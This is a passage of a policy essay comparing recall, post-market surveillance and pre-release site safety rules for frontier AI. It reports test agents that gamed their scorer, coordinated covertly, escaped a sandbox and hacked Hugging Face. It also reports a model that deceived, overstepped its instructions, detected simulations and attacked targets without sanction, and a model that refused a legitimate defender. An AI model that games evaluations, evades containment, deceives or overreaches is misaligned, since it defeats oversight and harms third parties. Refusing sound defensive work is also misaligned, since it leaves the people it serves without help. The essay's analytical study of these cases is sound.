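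Developers can at least use a licence to set out what honest users should do in a recall. The Stable Diffusion 1.5 licence requires users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version and reserves the right to restrict uses that break its terms. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under the Apache 2.0 licence, which includes no such duty, and OpenAI cannot revoke it for users who follow its terms. A developer that wants to be able to recall a model should therefore include the duty in the licence before release.

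Some new Chinese licences require certain large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, according to the House chairmen. The chairmen see this as a way to profit from customers who have become dependent. It would also give the developer a list of some of its biggest users, which it would need for a recall. The list would not include people planning a crime, because they would ignore the licence.

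If nobody knows who has a model, investigators can try to recognise it from its output. A developer can add a watermark, such as a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. Many watermarks depend on the software that runs the model, so a user can switch them off. Others are built into the weights, for example as an unusual answer the model gives to a secret question, and are harder to remove. Researchers with access to the weights can also compare two models to work out whether one descends from the other.

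Tracing can make a recall more complete, even though it cannot bring a model back. If a clinic's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, investigators who identify the model behind it can warn other clinics whose suppliers use the same model under different names. People reporting incidents with open-weight models often cannot identify the model involved, so tracing would also improve their reports. It would help less with a distilled model, which shares no weights with the original.

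Takedowns depend on a few large companies. Hubs can remove a model quickly once someone has identified it, but Casper and colleagues note that platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to find rule-breaking models among so many uploads. Cloud companies may have more influence over the largest models. For example, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at four bits each. That is far more memory than a home computer has, so most people would have to rent machines to run the model.

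A cloud company can easily stop selling access to a model as one of its own products. It is much harder to notice that a customer has loaded the same model onto a rented machine, unless the company inspects what its customers run, which many would object to. Ansari finds that platform controls can persist even when fine-tuning has removed the controls inside the model. But platform controls don't apply to people who use their own hardware, and developers keep finding ways to fit similar abilities into smaller models.

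### Making the targets harder to attack

If some copies will always survive, it makes sense to protect the people and systems that an attacker would use them against. Such protection is the only substitute for recall that works equally well whether the model was openly released, stolen or distilled.

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was partly an attempt to give defenders a head start. Trusted defenders with early access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. About five months later, GLM-5.3 was available to everyone. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

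Five months is useful but short, because once a vulnerability is found, someone has to write a patch and the owners of affected computers have to install it. A hospital that still runs ten-year-old software may not have installed the patch by the time an open-weight model can exploit the flaw. A government could therefore do more good by paying for those updates than by ordering a recall after the weights are public.

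For biological attacks, a narrower place to intervene is the sale of DNA. A person who gets instructions from a model may still need to order DNA, and the companies that make it can check whether an order matches a dangerous organism. Tse and colleagues cite making such checks mandatory as one way to make society more resilient. They also argue that the same model may be acceptable to release in a well-protected society and too dangerous in a poorly protected one. That is sensible, but anyone in the world can download the weights, so the developer would also have to consider the least protected countries.

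### What users gain from weights nobody can recall

The features that make an open-weight model hard to recall also protect its users. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June 2026, customers had no say in the decision and no copy of the model. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or receives a government order. This protection matters most when a government order is mistaken or political.

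Anyone who holds the weights can also investigate and correct a fault themselves. A hospital that finds its model giving wrong doses can retrain it that week and keep its patients' data on its own machines, whereas the customer of a hosted model has to report the problem and wait. Outside researchers can check the developer's claims in ways they could not through a chat window. These benefits depend on skilled people, whom many small organisations lack.

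Open weights can also help defenders. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reported that Hugging Face turned to Z.ai's GLM 5.2 while fighting off an attacker in July 2026, after a commercial frontier model refused to help. The refusal probably came from safeguards meant to stop hackers, whose requests can look much like a defender's.

The danger an open release adds depends on what people could already do without it. If a new model only does what existing tools can do, withholding it hurts its users a lot and barely hinders an attacker. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, argued that the warnings about GLM-5.3 had been overdone. By 6 October, more than a month after its release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it.

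That is some evidence against the worst fears, but a month is a short time, and attacks with open-weight models are hard to attribute because no developer has logs of them. Around the same time, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The House chairmen cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a different Chinese model, from DeepSeek, but that doesn't show how much the attacker needed the model.

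If each model is compared only with those already available, every release raises the baseline for the next. Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks has the same weakness. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the combined increase across releases. If a regulator let a hazard grow this way across several models of car, it could still recall them all. With open weights, it would have to notice the trend before the most dangerous model was released.

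## Whether post-market rules fit frontier AI better than site safety plans

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell, so there was no product to recall. Two months later, OpenAI cancelled the release of a different model after its own tests. Both events support rules that apply inside the developer's site before release. But many other harms appear only once large numbers of people use a model, which site safety plans do much less to address.

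### What only use can reveal

The operator of a chlorine tank can list the main ways the gas might escape, because the tank serves one purpose. No such short list exists for a general-purpose model, and Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations do not systematically write down how people might misuse their systems. Any list a developer did write would still be limited by its writers' experience. Williams and Scurrell point out that developers' internal testers are mostly adult technical professionals, who test for the failures they can imagine. In December 2021 a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. An adult tester might never have asked the question that led to this advice, and an adult user would probably have ignored it.

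Some evidence makes sense only when combined across companies. Suppose criminals use the same trick to get models from five developers to write fake invoices, and each developer notices four cases a month among millions of conversations, which look like noise. A regulator that received all 20, with nearly identical wording, would have good reason to investigate. The pattern is realistic. Williams and Scurrell cite a report by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers had planted malicious prompts in AI tools at more than 90 organisations in 2025.

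A product regulator also hears from people who have no stake in the product's success. A site regulator gets much of its information from documents the operator wrote, which is a weakness if the operator is slow to share bad news. Jackson (2026) writes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI's agents gained access to Australian government medical data and that the company apparently did not tell officials for weeks.

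Getting evidence late also does less harm when the correction is quick. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in about a day and Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in five hours, whereas car owners can wait a year for a part. But that speed helps only after somebody has noticed the fault, and fewer than half of organisations monitor the AI they have put into use, according to surveys that Williams and Scurrell cite. Among small firms, only 9% do. Post-market rules would therefore have to require companies to collect the evidence as well as report it.

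### Harms that leave no time to learn

A recall can go almost perfectly and still come too late. In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. *Certified Safe* recounts that the company had tested the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used as antifreeze. After doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths, the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists. They recovered all 234 gallons that remained, but more than 100 people had already died.

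Few recalls have recovered a larger share of the product, but a toxicity test before sale would have prevented all of those deaths. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

The argument is stronger for AI models that could help someone cause a disaster, because the first serious failure might kill far more people than the elixir did, before anyone had reported any harm.

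Acting at the developer's site also has practical advantages. Before release, a few people at one company decide what happens to the model, and a regulator can question all of them. After release, the model may run in thousands of products, and any correction disrupts customers who had no part in the decision. Some models also do harm before anyone decides to release them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

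OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the test in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. It switched off safeguards it uses in its products to see the models' full ability.

Many of the test's tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's investigation found that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model. Agents that got stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software service, and on 8 July some of them used a previously unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories.

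About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were trying to get the test's solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scorer. In both accounts, nobody had told the agents to attack a real company.

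Hugging Face found the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, and that the company had contained it and informed law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert inside OpenAI's network led staff to the agents. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, they linked the agents to the attack, and OpenAI told the public a day later.

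OpenAI had missed earlier warnings.

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents getting online when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after an outage, investigators found that agents had taken control of the shared software service. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July.

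The agents got out through a different flaw the next day. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Most of the attack came from a prototype intended for a small number of OpenAI's researchers. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, but the copies in the test ran with reduced safeguards. In later experiments, OpenAI found that giving a model the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT could make attacks of this kind over 100 times less likely. If that is right, monitoring how customers used GPT-5.6 Sol would have revealed little about the danger, and recalling it would not have stopped the prototype.

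In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### What a site plan would have changed

The incident resembled a site accident in one respect, because the hazard began on the operator's premises, escaped containment and damaged a neighbour. But OpenAI already had a safety framework and a sandbox, so the incident is poor evidence that a developer's own plan is enough.

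The chemical rules would have added an outside authority. Under those rules, an operator may have to review its safety report after a near miss, and the events of 5 July were clearly a near miss. An inspector who knew about those events could have asked why testing should resume two days later, but might still have accepted OpenAI's repairs, because nobody yet knew about the flaw that the agents used next.

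A good hazard analysis might have done more. British operators must identify neighbouring sites that could make an accident worse. The equivalent for an AI test would be outside services that a model has reason to attack. Hugging Face was an obvious candidate because it hosts datasets and other material that developers use for tests. In May, during a separate training run, an agent had already used an exposed login token to search Hugging Face for a file it needed.

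Chemical safety methods would still need changing, because an AI agent, unlike a chemical, can search for weaknesses in its containment. If a barrier fails once in every 10,000 attempts and 1,200 agents each make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 70%. When agents share what they learn, one that gets through can let out the rest. OpenAI concluded that it needed several independent controls, and it has accepted a 20% increase in computing for its new safety monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*.

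A kill switch alone would have made little difference, because OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test in June and decided not to. They needed a rule that if any agent got online without permission, the test would stop until someone senior had reviewed it.

Post-market methods were useful here too. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face, the victim, detected the attack before OpenAI did and contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its models were responsible. A regulator that took reports only from developers would have heard later. If Hugging Face could have sent its evidence to an AI regulator on 16 July, the regulator could have asked every major developer to check its tests that day.

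The independent investigation also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose the dates they would examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own response. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits that, while drafting, it considered whether the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, a concern that aviation accident investigators do not have.

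### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers' own plans can lead to cautious decisions, but companies may decide differently. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work because its upcoming model, Astra, might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were good enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had once promised to pause training if a model's abilities outran its controls, but it withdrew that promise in February. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had voluntarily told the government about the delay.

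On 1 September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level in the company's safety framework. The model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that this level requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. The company released the model two days after the announcement.

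On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. Digital Journal's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reported that internal testing had shown Astra did not meet OpenAI's safety standards. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said Astra showed high levels of deception. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that it was also willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back.

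Post-market reports would be a poor way to find deception, because a person the model has misled doesn't know there is anything to report. Testers who know the right answer are better placed to notice. OpenAI also spared its customers a later withdrawal by cancelling the release.

Jackson agreed with the decision but thought it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI was the one making it. The company was about to hold its annual developer event, and some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic. Rivals that are further behind have even more to gain by releasing a model that fails a safety test. One good decision doesn't show how often companies resist such pressure.

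There is also some reason to doubt that OpenAI's standard for release was strict enough. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, Britain's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale for 25 days. In simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models and created fake identities to deceive software developers. It often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave better in real use, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. An authority with the power to delay a release would have wanted these results before the model went on sale.

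OpenAI plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as the cancelled version, so someone needs to test each one for the same faults. If researchers keep using the cancelled version inside the company, it could still cause the kind of harm that the prototype did in July.

### Approval before sale and surveillance afterwards

Drug and aircraft regulators check products before sale and monitor them afterwards. *Certified Safe* proposes the same combination for AI, based mainly on the FAA's type certificate. The rules would apply to any model whose planned training compute exceeds a high threshold.

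1. Before training, the developer describes the model, gives a timetable and estimates how its abilities will grow. The regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures, then authorises training.
2. During training, the regulator monitors progress and writes a list of requirements for release. The developer plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
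4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card, which states how the developer may release the model and what safety measures must continue afterwards.

Starting before training is important because a rule that applied only when a company wanted to sell a model would have missed the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. The proposal could have covered that prototype if its training was above the threshold, though *Certified Safe* lists unauthorised use inside the company as one of its five main challenges.

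Approval would also make later surveillance easier. Investigators could compare a model's behaviour with its deployment card, as they compare a drug's effects with its label or an aircraft with its approved design.

Two layers of checking can be much safer than one. If approval catches 80% of dangerous faults and surveillance catches 70% of the rest before they do serious harm, 6% get through. This assumes the layers fail independently, which they did not in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA misjudged the flight software during certification, then relied on Boeing's analysis again after the first crash. If an AI regulator used the developer's own tests at both stages, a model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test could pass both.

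*Certified Safe* cites American commercial aviation, which by its count had two deaths between 2010 and 2024. A collision over Washington in January 2025 killed 67 people. The safety record is still excellent, but certification is only one cause, along with pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation.

The main objection to approval is that nobody knows how to test a frontier model well enough. Ziosi and colleagues describe a lack of stable scientific consensus on how to manage its risks. *Certified Safe* accepts much of this, and its list of challenges includes writing a complete set of requirements and designing experiments that reliably show a model meets them. It therefore asks governments and companies to prepare for approval by improving their tests. A certificate based on weak tests could do harm by persuading hospitals or banks that a model is safer than it is.

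Approval also takes time. The 1938 drug law gave the FDA 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. OpenAI planned to replace GPT-6 Astra within about two months of its release. With a 180-day review, a developer would often have a better model ready before the regulator finished reviewing the last one. This delay gives some weight to the Trump administration's worry about foreign competitors. *Certified Safe* also concedes that a computation threshold may include safe models, whose developers would face the delay for no benefit.

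Vehicle regulators in the United States made the opposite choice. Makers certify their own cars, so buyers get new cars without waiting, but some buyers are the first to discover the defects. That trade-off seems reasonable for an AI model that gives bad tax advice, but it would be reckless for one that could help a novice make a biological weapon.

### Which instrument acts in time

Neither approach suits every hazard, because the useful moment to act differs so much.

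| Hazard | What acts in time | What it needs to work |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring accidents with a hosted model | Post-market reports, followed by correction or rollback | Reports from users as well as the developer; usage data; an earlier version that still works |
| Misuse of a hosted model | Tested safeguards before release for the gravest misuse; monitoring and correction for the rest | Independent testers; a channel for reporting jailbreaks; warnings shared between developers |
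| Misuse of open weights | A decision before publication | Tests on versions with their safeguards removed; someone outside the company who can delay publication |
| Escape or theft before release | A site plan that an outside authority inspects | Clear rules for stopping a test; reports of near misses; the power to halt work |
| Slow harm spread over many users | Long-term surveillance | Data on what happens to users over months; a comparison with similar people who do not use the model |

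Misuse of a hosted model is the hardest case to assign to one approach. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes how the company strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions before it released GPT-6 Astra. That was necessary because a single attack with such a model could be very damaging. But attackers keep inventing new jailbreaks, and tests before release cannot include ones that nobody has thought of. A developer can reasonably learn from the first cases of ordinary fraud and block the rest, but for mass-casualty weapons it has to assume that a skilled attacker will test its safeguards on the first day.

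Developers cannot recall open weights once they are published, so they have to decide whether a model is safe to release beforehand. OpenAI recognised this in July 2025, when it delayed its open-weight model for more safety testing. Its head of research, Aidan Clark, wrote that "this one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

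Escapes by AI agents and thefts of model weights require the same inspections but somewhat different precautions. When OpenAI's own agents escaped, the company could shut them down and restrict access to the weights because it still controlled the computers they ran on. After a theft, the thief has a working copy and the developer can only warn people. A regulator would therefore want to know about a failed attempt to steal weights, which the EU's incident reports might leave out because nobody had been harmed.

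Slow harms, by contrast, leave little to find at the developer's site. Williams and Scurrell argue that emotional dependence and the loss of skills build up over months of use, so a fixed set of tests before release cannot detect them. Suppose a school gives its pupils an AI tutor, and after a week they finish their homework faster. Researchers would need an exam taken without the tutor, months later, to tell whether the pupils had learned less than those at a similar school. By then the developer may have replaced the model twice, so researchers would have to follow the pupils across versions, and the tutor's maker would have to record which version each class used.
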